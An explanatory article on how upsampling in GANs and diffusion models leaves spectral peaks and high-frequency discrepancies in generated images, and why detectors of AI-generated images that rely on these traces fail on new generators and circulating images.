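# Upsampling Artifacts as Shortcuts in Detectors of AI-Generated Images

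## What does a detector of AI-generated images look at, and what is an image spectrum?

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier that labels a picture as real or as the output of an image-generating model (a generator). Most generators build a picture by enlarging small internal grids of numbers. This step, called upsampling, leaves faint, regular patterns that many detectors learn to recognize during training. These detectors can score almost perfectly on pictures like those in their training data but do badly on pictures from a new generator, or on copies that a website has resized and compressed. Researchers study the patterns mainly through the image's spectrum, which describes how quickly its brightness varies from place to place.

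### Detectors and their scores

Developers train a detector on images labelled as real or generated. They adjust the internal numbers of a neural network until it gives generated images high scores and real images low ones. They don't specify which property of an image the network should use. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and the detector classifies an image as generated if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

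People are poor at telling AI-generated images from photographs. In a web experiment described in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to distinguish photographs from pictures made by the generator Midjourney. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector that does much better on such pictures is probably using evidence that people miss, and its users can judge that evidence only through test scores.

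Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of generated images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real images that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of real images that it accepts. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. One detector they trained, PE-518, flagged 22.83 percent of the generated or edited images and 1.72 percent of the genuine photographs, which gives a balanced accuracy of 60.55 percent.

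A detector's high recall means little unless its false positive rate is also known. *SSAFE* (2026) reports that a detector trained on the OpenFake dataset caught every image from the generator GPT-Image-1. But the same detector classified only 29.7 percent of modern real photographs as real, so its false positive rate on them was 70.3 percent.

Precision is the share of flagged images that are generated, and it depends on how common generated images are. At PE-518's rates, about 93 percent of the flags on the Yu collection are correct. In a stream of 10,000 images with only 100 generated, the same rates would yield about 23 correct flags and 170 false ones, a precision of 12 percent. Average precision, a common summary figure, is the mean of the precision values calculated at each generated image when the test images are ranked by score.

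The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can be high even if the detector misses most fakes when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) applied an existing detector to images from five generators of a type it had not been trained on. Its average AUC was 0.914, but it caught 25.7 percent of the fakes when the threshold was set so that only 1 percent of real images raised a false alarm.

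### Spatial frequency and the spectrum

A row of eight pixels is enough to show what frequency means in an image. The numbers below are the pixels' brightness values on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Slow wave | 160, 151, 130, 109, 100, 109, 130, 151 |
| Alternation | 160, 100, 160, 100, 160, 100, 160, 100 |
| Slow wave plus faint alternation | 161, 150, 131, 108, 101, 108, 131, 150 |

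The slow wave takes all eight pixels to complete one cycle, so its frequency is 1/8 cycle per pixel. The alternating row completes a cycle every two pixels, so its frequency is 1/2. This is the highest frequency pixels can represent, called the Nyquist frequency, because a cycle needs at least one bright and one dark pixel. A wave above the Nyquist frequency has the same values at the pixel positions as a slower wave. For example, a cosine of 5/8 cycle per pixel matches a cosine of 3/8 at every pixel.

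The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a row contains. For a row of $N$ values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ it computes

$$X_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine that complete $k$ cycles across the row, and the sum is large when the row resembles them. The squared size $|X_k|^2$ is the power at that frequency. For the alternating row, $X_0$ is 130 (the average brightness), $X_4$ is 30, and every other entry is zero. The third row differs from the slow wave by one brightness step per pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, but its $X_4$ is 1, while the slow wave's is 0. A faint pattern that repeats at a fixed spacing is concentrated at one point of the spectrum, where it stands out if the rest of the picture contributes little.

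An image has a two-dimensional spectrum, with one value for each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies. Some researchers use the discrete cosine transform instead of the Fourier transform. It builds the image from cosines alone, and JPEG compression also uses it. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) plot the resulting spectrum as a heat map, with low frequencies at the top left and high ones at the bottom right.

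Photographs have a characteristic spectrum. Neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, so slow waves account for most of the picture, and only edges and fine texture need fast ones. Average power falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter.

To compare such curves, researchers reduce the two-dimensional spectrum $S$ to one dimension. They average it around circles centred on zero frequency:

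$$P(r) = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{(k,l)\in C_r} S_{k,l}.$$

Here $C_r$ is the set of frequency pairs $(k,l)$ at a distance of about $r$ from zero, and $n_r$ is the number of pairs in it. The result is the radial power spectrum, which some papers call the reduced spectrum or azimuthal average. Papers scale the radius differently. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) measures it in cycles per pixel and stops at 0.5. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) sets it to 1 at the corner of the spectrum, where the horizontal and vertical frequencies both reach their limit. On that scale, a purely horizontal or vertical wave reaches at most about 0.71, so the range above 0.75, which several of the studies focus on, contains only diagonal detail.

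### How generators turn a small grid into a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other, but only the generator is needed to make images after training. It turns a short list of random numbers into a tiny grid, then enlarges the grid in steps, applying learned filters at each step. In StyleGAN, a GAN well known for its portraits, the grid starts at 4×4 and doubles eight times to reach 1024×1024 pixels.

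To train a diffusion model, developers corrupt real images in many small steps, each of which reduces the pixel values slightly and adds random noise, and a network learns to predict the noise in the result. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The picture stays at full size throughout, but at every denoising step the network, commonly a U-Net, shrinks its input to a small grid through several levels and then upsamples it again.

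A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, denoises a small latent grid instead of pixels to save computation (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). It relies on an autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image to the small grid and a decoder network that turns such a grid back into pixels. In the models that Corvi and colleagues examined, the decoder enlarges the grid by a factor of 4 or 8 in each direction, so at a factor of 8 a 64×64 grid becomes a 512×512 picture. The whole picture passes through the decoder, whatever its subject. Many autoregressive generators, which predict an image piece by piece (Shirvani, 2026), also predict the entries of a small grid and use a decoder to produce the pixels.

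### Three spectral signatures

Papers on generated images often fail to distinguish three ways in which their spectra can differ from a photograph's. Each difference can occur without the others, and a detector that relies on one may miss another.

Spectral peaks are isolated points of excess energy caused by a pattern that repeats at a fixed pixel spacing, like the faint alternation in the table above. Corvi and colleagues used a denoising filter to remove the visible content from 1,000 images per generator, then averaged the spectra. Latent diffusion models that enlarge by a factor of 4 showed peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, and one that enlarges by a factor of 8 showed them at multiples of 1/8. The peak positions matched the architecture, although the models had trained on different pictures.

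A high-frequency discrepancy is a wrong level or slope across a broad band of the spectrum, with or without a peak. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) fitted the curve $b_1 (k/k_T)^{b_2}$ to the radial spectrum above a threshold $k_T$ of 0.75, where $b_1$ is the amount of high-frequency content and $b_2$ is the rate at which it falls. The spectra of their real portraits fell at first with an exponent of about −4, while those of most generators were nearly flat, with an exponent below 1 in magnitude.

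Whether generated images have too much or too little high-frequency energy depends on the type of generator. Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the same bedroom photographs. Four of the GANs produced too much energy at high frequencies, while the diffusion models tended to produce too little near the highest frequencies. A detector that had learned to treat excess fine detail as a sign of a fake would misclassify many of the diffusion images.

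The spectra of real photographs also vary. An exponent of −4 is much steeper than the general law for photographs, especially since Dzanic and colleagues averaged magnitudes rather than squared magnitudes. Their portraits came from the FFHQ collection, whose images, according to Corvi and colleagues, had already been interpolated, which smooths an image and removes fine detail. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from how the real photographs were prepared.

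Schwarz and colleagues found that StyleGAN2, the successor of StyleGAN, produces an upturn at the very end of the spectrum, meaning that the last few values of the radial curve rise. A checkerboard of single pixels has its energy at exactly this point, the corner where the horizontal and vertical frequencies both reach their limit. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (Jung and Keuper, 2020) shows a generated face with such an excess, where sharpening reveals a grid even in the plain background.

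Real spectra also level off near the highest frequencies, so a flattening curve is weak evidence that an image is generated unless it is compared with the spectra of real images. The averaging method also affects the curve. Schwarz and colleagues saw a marked upturn when they averaged the spectra of many images and then took the logarithm, but not when they took the logarithm of each spectrum first. This may be because a minority of images with strong upturns dominates the plain average.

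Radial averaging can hide spectral peaks. In a 256×256 image, the circle at 1/4 cycle per pixel passes through about 400 values of the spectrum. If four of them are ten times as strong as their neighbours, the average rises by only 9 percent. At the corner of the spectrum, the circle passes through very few values, so an excess there survives averaging. Schwarz and colleagues warn that images with the same radial spectrum can look very different. An image with a normal-looking radial curve may therefore still contain upsampling traces. For this reason, Ricker and colleagues looked for grid patterns in two-dimensional spectra and used the radial curve for broad discrepancies.

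### Shortcuts and the gap between test and use

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It passes a test on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes change places.

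A shortcut is defined by how a rule performs on two kinds of test. In an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test, the images come from the same source and the same processing as the training images, usually through a random split of one collection. In an out-of-distribution test, the images differ from the training images in some systematic way. A rule that memorised the training images fails both tests, a shortcut passes only the i.i.d. test, and the intended rule passes both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans by recognising the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combining this with how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. They also note that some shortcuts are high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the eye.

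Detectors of generated images have scored very well for years on test images drawn from the same distribution as their training images. Frank and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate real portraits from StyleGAN portraits. It reached 75.78 percent accuracy on the raw pixels and 100 percent on the cosine transform of the same images. Dzanic and colleagues reached 99.2 percent on uncompressed high-resolution images using little more than the two fitted numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$.

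Newer detectors are much larger, but the gap remains. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors, the mean AUC is 0.859 on the ordinary test generators and about 0.75 on a harder set. Both comparisons use the same real images, so the generated images explain the whole difference. The drop on circulating images is larger. Yu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy for PE-518 of 99.82 percent on Synthbuster, a collection of diffusion images, and a mean of 95.00 percent over eight earlier benchmarks, but 60.55 percent on their own collection of circulating images. All ten visual detectors they tested scored below their earlier averages. A better threshold would not have fixed this, because every detector's AUC also fell, by 7 to 45 points. But the collection mixes wholly generated scenes with small edits, screenshots and compressed copies, so we cannot tell from these scores alone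 which cue stopped working.

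## How does upsampling leave a pattern in the spectrum?

An upsampling step that doubles the width and height of a grid has to fill four positions for every input value. The simplest way to explain the resulting pattern is to count how many input values contribute to each output pixel. Working out how the step changes the spectrum gives a more general explanation, which also covers the faint traces that remain after smoothing.

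### Uneven overlap

In a transposed convolution, the network multiplies each value of the small grid by a short list of weights, the kernel, and adds the result to the large grid. The stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring results, so a stride of 2 doubles the size of the grid. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) pointed out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the results overlap unevenly if the kernel's length is not a multiple of the stride. The table shows a row of four ones enlarged with a stride of 2 and the kernel [1, 1, 1].

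| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | |
| From input 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| From input 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| From input 4 | | | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the ends, the output alternates between 1 and 2 even though the input is constant. In an image this happens in both directions and the two patterns multiply, so the pixels take the values 1, 2 and 4. This pattern is the sum of a constant 2.25, vertical and horizontal stripes of amplitude 0.75 each, and a checkerboard of amplitude 0.25. In the two-dimensional spectrum, the stripes produce peaks at the ends of the two axes, and the checkerboard produces a weaker peak at the corner.

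In principle, training could remove the alternation. If the kernel is [a, b, c], every second output receives only the centre weight, and the outputs between them receive both outer weights. The row then alternates between $b$ and $a+c$ unless the two are equal, as they are for the kernel [1, 2, 1]. A real layer combines many input grids, each with its own kernel, so the weights have to balance across all of them. Odena and colleagues argued that this restricts the available filters and that it is hard for networks to avoid the pattern completely.

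An even overlap doesn't guarantee a smooth result either. A kernel $[a, b, c, d]$ with a stride of 2 puts two weights on every output, but the outputs still alternate unless $a+c = b+d$. Odena and colleagues observed that networks with such kernels often learned weights that produced milder versions of the pattern. A pattern can appear even without overlap. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) fed a row of ones to a transposed convolution with random weights, a kernel of length 3 and a stride of 3. The output repeated the kernel every three samples.

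To find the source of the visible patterns, Odena and colleagues compared GANs with different upsampling layers. When the last two layers used transposed convolutions, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used one, the four-pixel pattern disappeared. Both patterns disappeared when every layer used resize-convolution, which enlarges the grid by copying each value to its neighbours and then applies an ordinary convolution. The same differences appeared in images from untrained networks with random weights, so adversarial training can't have created the patterns there. However, Odena and colleagues judged the images by eye, and Frank and colleagues later found traces in the spectra of images from generators that use interpolation.

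Adversarial training can still add a pattern of its own. The generator learns from a gradient, which measures how a change in each pixel would affect the discriminator's output. Computing this gradient through a strided convolution amounts to a transposed convolution, so some pixels get a much larger gradient than their neighbours. Odena and colleagues tested this using a generator with no bias for or against checkerboards. Its images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild pattern when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

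### Inserting zeros copies the spectrum

*Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) describes upsampling as two steps. The network inserts a zero after every value, then applies a filter that replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. The network learns the filter's weights in a transposed convolution, but in nearest-neighbour upsampling the filter is always [1, 1], which replaces each inserted zero with a copy of the value before it.

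The effect of the zeros follows from the Fourier transform. Take a row $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ with spectrum $X_k$, and let $y$ be the row of length $2N$ with $y_{2n} = x_n$ and $y_{2n+1} = 0$. Its spectrum is

$$Y_k = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{m=0}^{2N-1} y_m\, e^{-2\pi i km/2N} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

The zeros drop out of the sum, and the 2 in $m = 2n$ cancels the 2 in the exponent's denominator. For $k < N$ the result is $X_k/2$. For $k = N + j$ the exponential gains a factor $e^{-2\pi i n}$, which equals 1 for every whole number $n$, so

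$$Y_{N+j} = \tfrac{1}{2}X_j.$$

The longer row therefore contains two copies of the old spectrum, each at half strength. The second copy begins at index $N$, the Nyquist frequency of the new row, so the average brightness is copied to that frequency. For example, the row 100, 100, 100, 100 becomes 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, which is a constant 50 plus a wave that alternates between +50 and −50. A slow wave of 1/16 cycle per pixel on the new grid has its copy at 9/16, which is the same as 7/16 at the pixel positions.

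A filter multiplies each frequency by its own factor and moves nothing between frequencies. It removes a copy only if its factor is zero wherever the copy has energy. For the kernel [a, b, c], the size of the factor at the Nyquist frequency is $|b - a - c|$, so the filter blocks the copy of the average when $b = a + c$, which is also the condition for even output. With [1, 1, 1], the factor is 3 at zero frequency and 1 at the Nyquist frequency. A zero-inserted row of ones has an average of 0.5 and an alternation of 0.5. The filter turns these into 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the values 1 and 2 in the table.

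The copy of the average is prominent because the average is usually the strongest component of a grid and sits at a single frequency. Studies of generated sound, where a row of samples replaces a row of pixels, show why the average stays strong inside a network. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) points to biases, constants that a layer adds to its output, and to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Both push the average away from zero. In *Upsampling layers for music source separation*, Pons, Serrà and colleagues (2021) fed untrained upsampling layers either a constant signal or random noise with an average of zero. Zero insertion and transposed convolution produced clear tones from the constant signal but no visible tones from the noise.

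Each further doubling moves the existing peaks to lower frequencies and copies them. A pattern that repeated every two pixels now repeats every four, so its peak moves from 1/2 to 1/4 cycle per pixel, and inserting zeros adds copies at higher frequencies. Frequencies above 1/2 cycle per pixel produce the same pixel values as lower ones, so the only distinct peaks are those listed below.

| Doublings | Possible peaks besides the average, in cycles per pixel |
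|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2 |

In two dimensions, peaks can appear at every pair of these frequencies, including pairs in which one frequency is zero. In the spectrum of a face from a generator with two successive upsampling steps, Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at 1/4 and 3/4 of the width and height. Their plots have zero frequency in the centre, so these spots are at 1/4 cycle per pixel on either side of it, as the table predicts. Corvi and colleagues also found peaks where the table predicts, at multiples of 1/4 for decoders that enlarge by 4 and multiples of 1/8 for decoders that enlarge by 8. Copies from early upsampling steps pass through more later filters than copies from the last step.

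The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, and their heights depend on the filters. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* tested this with DAC, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs audio. It compared four versions with the same architecture, trained on three music collections. Two versions shared a collection but started from different random weights. All four had peaks at the same frequencies, with slightly different heights. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) attributes the whole fingerprint to the architecture alone. That is too strong, because a network with the same architecture would have no peaks if its filters happened to block the spectral copies.

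### Why smoothing leaves a remainder

After upsampling doubles the resolution, the original content occupies frequencies up to 1/4 cycle per pixel, and the copies occupy the range from 1/4 to 1/2. An ideal filter would keep the lower range unchanged and block the upper one. But the factor by which a short kernel multiplies each frequency changes gradually with frequency, so it can be zero at a few points but not over a whole range.

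The calculation is simple for the kernel [1, 1]. Let $d$ be the frequency of a wave in radians per pixel, so that $\pi$ is the Nyquist frequency. The filter multiplies the wave by

$$|1 + e^{-id}| = 2\cos(d/2).$$

The copy is at $d + \pi$, where the factor is $2\sin(d/2)$. Zero insertion made the wave and its copy equally strong, so after filtering their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{copy}}{\text{original}} = \tan(d/2).$$

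Applying [1, 1] twice is the same as applying [1, 2, 1] once, and applying it four times is the same as applying [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] once. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Richard Zhang (2019) used these filters to smooth grids before shrinking them in image classifiers. In upsampling, each application of [1, 1] multiplies the copy's relative size by $\tan(d/2)$, so the relative size is $\tan^2(d/2)$ for [1, 2, 1] and $\tan^4(d/2)$ for [1, 4, 6, 4, 1].

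| Wave on the enlarged grid | [1, 1] | [1, 2, 1] | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels per cycle ($d = \pi/16$) | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 16 pixels per cycle ($d = \pi/8$) | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
| 8 pixels per cycle ($d = \pi/4$) | 41% | 17% | 2.9% |

All three filters completely remove the copy of a constant and nearly remove the copies of slow waves, but they leave more of the copies of finer detail. *dCoNNear* (2025), a study of networks that model human hearing, reports the same difference for nearest-neighbour upsampling. The trained network showed no obvious extra peaks in response to a step, but noticeable ones in response to a 1-kHz tone.

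If these filters cancel the copy of a constant, something else must cause an exact peak at 1/2 in the finished image. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) notes that even and odd pixels remain distinguishable after nearest-neighbour upsampling and, less clearly, after smoother upsampling, and that functions such as ReLU can create new high frequencies. For example, if values vary more at even positions than at odd ones, ReLU gives the two groups different averages, which creates a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

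Developers could use longer filters, but these also weaken the detail that the filters are meant to keep. At 1/4 cycle per pixel, the filter [1, 1] preserves 71 percent of a wave's amplitude, while [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] preserves only 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues add that an image with too little high-frequency content looks blurry, which makes it easy to recognise as fake.

The copies may also be useful to the network. In 2021, Pons and colleagues compared interpolation methods in networks that separate the instruments in a recording. Zero insertion scored 5.23 decibels and nearest-neighbour copying 5.17 (higher is better). Linear interpolation scored 4.62, and sinc interpolation, the standard way to remove all copies, came last with 4.52. They had expected this, because the copies give later layers high-frequency material to shape. However, listeners preferred interpolation methods, and the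 study tested audio rather than images, so it shows only that removing every copy can lower a network's score.

### StyleGAN with three upsamplers

Frank and colleagues tested the effect of smoothing on a complete generator by training three versions of StyleGAN on the same bedroom photographs at 256×256 pixels. The first version copied each pixel to its neighbours. The second kept StyleGAN's own method, which copies the pixels and then smooths them with the filter [1, 2, 1]. The third replaced that filter with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, describes a smoothing filter after each upsampling layer.

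Copying is equivalent to applying the filter [1, 1], so it adds one more factor of $\tan(d/2)$. StyleGAN's method leaves $\tan^3(d/2)$, and the version with the longest filter leaves $\tan^5(d/2)$. The table compares these predictions for $d = \pi/8$ with the accuracy of linear classifiers that Frank and colleagues trained to separate real from generated images of bedrooms, using either the pixels or their cosine transform.

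| Upsampler | Predicted copy | Accuracy on pixels | Accuracy on the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 20% | 74.77% | 98.24% |
| Copying, then [1, 2, 1] | 0.8% | 62.13% | 85.96% |
| Copying, then [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0.03% | 52.64% | 84.20% |

The average spectra, each from 10,000 images, became smoother as the filters grew, and their grid-like pattern became weaker. Only the upsampler differed by design, so this is good evidence that upsampling causes at least part of the pattern. Comparing different GANs gives weaker evidence because they also differ in their layers, training procedures and often their training images.

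The accuracies follow the prediction less closely. Between the last two rows, the predicted copy shrinks by a factor of about 25, but the accuracy on the transform falls by less than two percentage points, which Frank and colleagues called surprisingly little. They fitted another linear classifier that keeps only the most useful frequencies. For the version with the longest filter, those frequencies still formed a grid. A small convolutional network separated all three versions from real photographs without error.

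The prediction covers one linear step, while StyleGAN applies learned filters and nonlinear functions after each of its six doublings from 4×4 to 256×256. The classifier also used the logarithm of each coefficient, rescaled to a common range, so a very weak but consistent difference could count as much as a strong one. A longer filter blurs more and may remove enough fine detail for the classifier to detect the loss. Frank and colleagues trained only one network per upsampler, so the small gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

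### Why learned filters don't remove the copies

Generators apply learned filters after upsampling, which could in principle cancel any artifacts it leaves. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) tested this with a small autoencoder that halved the size of an image and then restored it. When the autoencoder was trained only to match pixels, transposed convolution added a lot of high-frequency energy, while interpolation left too little.

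They then added a penalty for errors in the radial power spectrum to the training objective. A single 3×3 filter after the upsampling step couldn't correct the spectrum even with a heavy penalty, and neither could three such filters. Three 5×5 filters removed most of the error. In this experiment, correcting the spectrum required both the penalty and enough adjustable weights.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the generator separately from the discriminator to see which one caused the spectral errors. They trained a generator to reproduce ten fixed images from ten random codes, penalising the squared error at each pixel. Some of these images were artificial, with two equally strong bands of energy, one at a low frequency and one at a high frequency. With bilinear upsampling, which interpolates linearly in both directions, the generator reproduced the high band poorly throughout training. With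 nearest-neighbour upsampling, it learned the high band late. With zero insertion, it learned both bands at about the same speed but had a large error at the highest frequency, where the checkerboard pattern appears.

This error disappeared when Schwarz and colleagues added a penalty on the logarithm of the spectrum. A faint pattern barely changes the squared pixel error, but on a logarithmic scale a tenfold excess counts equally whether the expected energy is large or small. The generator could therefore remove the checkerboard once the objective was sensitive to it. The penalty helped less with bilinear upsampling, which suggests that restoring missing detail is harder than suppressing an excess. The task had only ten images, so the result shows what the filters can do, but a full GAN may not find the same solution.

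### Limited filters

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal proposed a cause that doesn't depend on copies. A small filter on a large grid has few weights and many frequencies to control, so it can't change one frequency without changing its neighbours. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, calculated the correlation between two diagonally adjacent frequencies for a filter of width $k$ on a grid of width $D$, assuming independent random starting weights:

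$$|\text{corr}| = \frac{\sin^2(\pi k/D)}{k^2 \sin^2(\pi/D)}.$$

For a 5×5 filter, the correlation between neighbouring frequencies is 0.23 on an 8×8 grid and 0.995 on a 128×128 grid. Measurements on the filters of a GAN trained on faces agreed with the formula. Apart from the copies that upsampling makes, the highest frequencies can come only from the last layers, where the grid is large and neighbouring frequencies are almost perfectly correlated. Every layer can contribute to low frequencies. Fine detail should therefore be harder for a convolutional generator to learn than broad shapes.

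GANs may do badly on fine detail only because photographs contain so little of it. To test this, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal reversed the sign of every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern, which swaps an image's low and high frequencies without losing information. They trained three GANs on the altered images, undid the change in the generated images, and compared those with real images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how much two sets of images differ in features extracted by an image classifier, so lower is better.

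| GAN | Faces | Faces with frequencies swapped | Bedrooms | Bedrooms with frequencies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 20.97 | 328.72 | 55.14 | 283.02 |
| PG-GAN | 8.66 | 23.12 | 36.65 | 69.03 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.08 | 343.57 | 22.49 | 260.84 |

All three did worse even though the altered images had plenty of high-frequency energy, so a scarcity of that energy can't explain the result. A limit on the filters can, and it would also explain a high-frequency discrepancy in a generator without visible spectral peaks. But the copying of spectra, unlike a limit on the filters, predicts isolated peaks at 1/4 or 1/2 cycle per pixel.

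The experiment doesn't establish that correlated filter frequencies are the main cause, because interpolation also weakens high frequencies and StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling. Schwarz and colleagues tested a generator with zero insertion that also had small learned filters, yet it learned a strong high band as quickly as a low one. Part of the effect that Khayatkhoei and Elgammal measured may therefore come from the choice of upsampler. PG-GAN's much smaller losses also show that the size of the effect varies a good deal between convolutional generators.

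### A weak signal from the discriminator

A GAN's generator has no target image to copy, so it can correct only the errors that the discriminator detects. In another test, Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's gradient. On the artificial images with two equally strong bands, the high band improved about as fast as the low one. The gradient was a poor guide wherever the energy was low. Photographs have low energy at high frequencies, which makes the discriminator seem insensitive to high frequencies as such.

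This explains why a generator doesn't learn to suppress a faint pattern even when its filters could, which upsampling alone doesn't explain. Schwarz and colleagues also found that all the usual methods of shrinking a grid inside the discriminator introduced errors into the guidance it gives the generator, which fits Odena and colleagues' earlier result with strided discriminators.

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal concluded instead that the fault lies with the generator. They changed the generator to produce low frequencies first and then shift them to high ones. StyleGAN2's FID on the altered faces fell from 343.57 to 7.17, and they inferred that the discriminator had been able to guide the training. But the altered faces had strong high frequencies, and Schwarz and colleagues also found that discriminators handle those well. The two results conflict only if one applies the inference to ordinary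 photographs, whose high frequencies are weak.

Schwarz and colleagues then gave complete GANs a second discriminator that received only the radial power spectrum. On 64×64-pixel portraits, this greatly reduced but didn't eliminate the peak at the highest frequency for a generator that upsampled by zero insertion. The choice of upsampler still mattered, because a simple classifier that used only the shape of the radial curve identified this generator's images with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for a generator with bilinear upsampling.

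StyleGAN2's bilinear upsampling should produce too little high-frequency energy, yet the model's spectrum turns upward at the highest frequencies, so this upturn is poor evidence for the simple account of copied spectra. Further training with the second discriminator lowered the spectral classifier's accuracy on dog pictures from 92 to 66 percent, but the FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. On portraits at 1024×1024 pixels, accuracy fell only from 99 to 94 percent and the upturn remained. A better signal from the discriminator was therefore not enough to correct the upturn, at least in the form Schwarz and colleagues tried.

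## Do diffusion models and other newer generators leave such traces?

Diffusion models also upsample small grids, but the two main designs do so at different points. A pixel-space diffusion model, which denoises the picture itself, does all its upsampling inside the U-Net, at every denoising step. The U-Net estimates the noise, and the model subtracts a scaled part of that estimate from the picture.

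An upsampling pattern can therefore enter the picture only through the noise estimates, a little at a time, and later steps may remove it along with the remaining noise. A U-Net also has connections that carry full-size detail past the small grids, so fine detail doesn't have to come from upsampling. Developers train the U-Net by comparing each estimate with the noise they added, so it has an exact target for every pixel, unlike a GAN's generator.

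A latent diffusion model upsamples in the same way while it denoises the small grid, then upsamples again in its decoder, typically eightfold. The decoder runs once, at the end, so no later step can correct any peaks it leaves at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. Latent diffusion images should therefore resemble GAN images more than pixel-space diffusion images in this respect.

### The first measurements

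Researchers began to test this in 2022. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 images per generator, subtracted a denoised copy from each, averaged what remained (the noise residuals), and took the Fourier transform of the average. Ricker and colleagues instead computed a spectrum for each of 10,000 images per generator and averaged the spectra. The table shows both groups' results for diffusion models and for two autoregressive generators, Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini. A dash means the generator was not part of that measurement.

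| Generator | Pixels come from | Peaks (Corvi and colleagues) | Grid (Ricker and colleagues) | High-frequency energy (Ricker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, IDDPM | U-Net | – | almost none | clearly too low |
| ADM | U-Net | much weaker | almost none | clearly too low |
| PNDM | U-Net | – | almost none | slightly too low |
| DALL·E 2 | U-Net | much weaker | – | – |
| GLIDE | U-Net | strong | – | – |
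| Latent Diffusion | decoder | strong | clear, but weaker than in GANs | raised, as in most GANs |
| Stable Diffusion | decoder | strong | very faint | above real images throughout |
| Taming Transformers, DALL·E Mini | decoder | strong | – | – |

Most of the table fits the expectation that decoders leave peaks and U-Nets don't. The exception is GLIDE, an early OpenAI text-to-image model, which has strong peaks but no latent decoder. Ricker and colleagues suggested that Latent Diffusion's grid comes from training its autoencoder against a discriminator, as in a GAN. But the decoder also adds a final round of upsampling, and their comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

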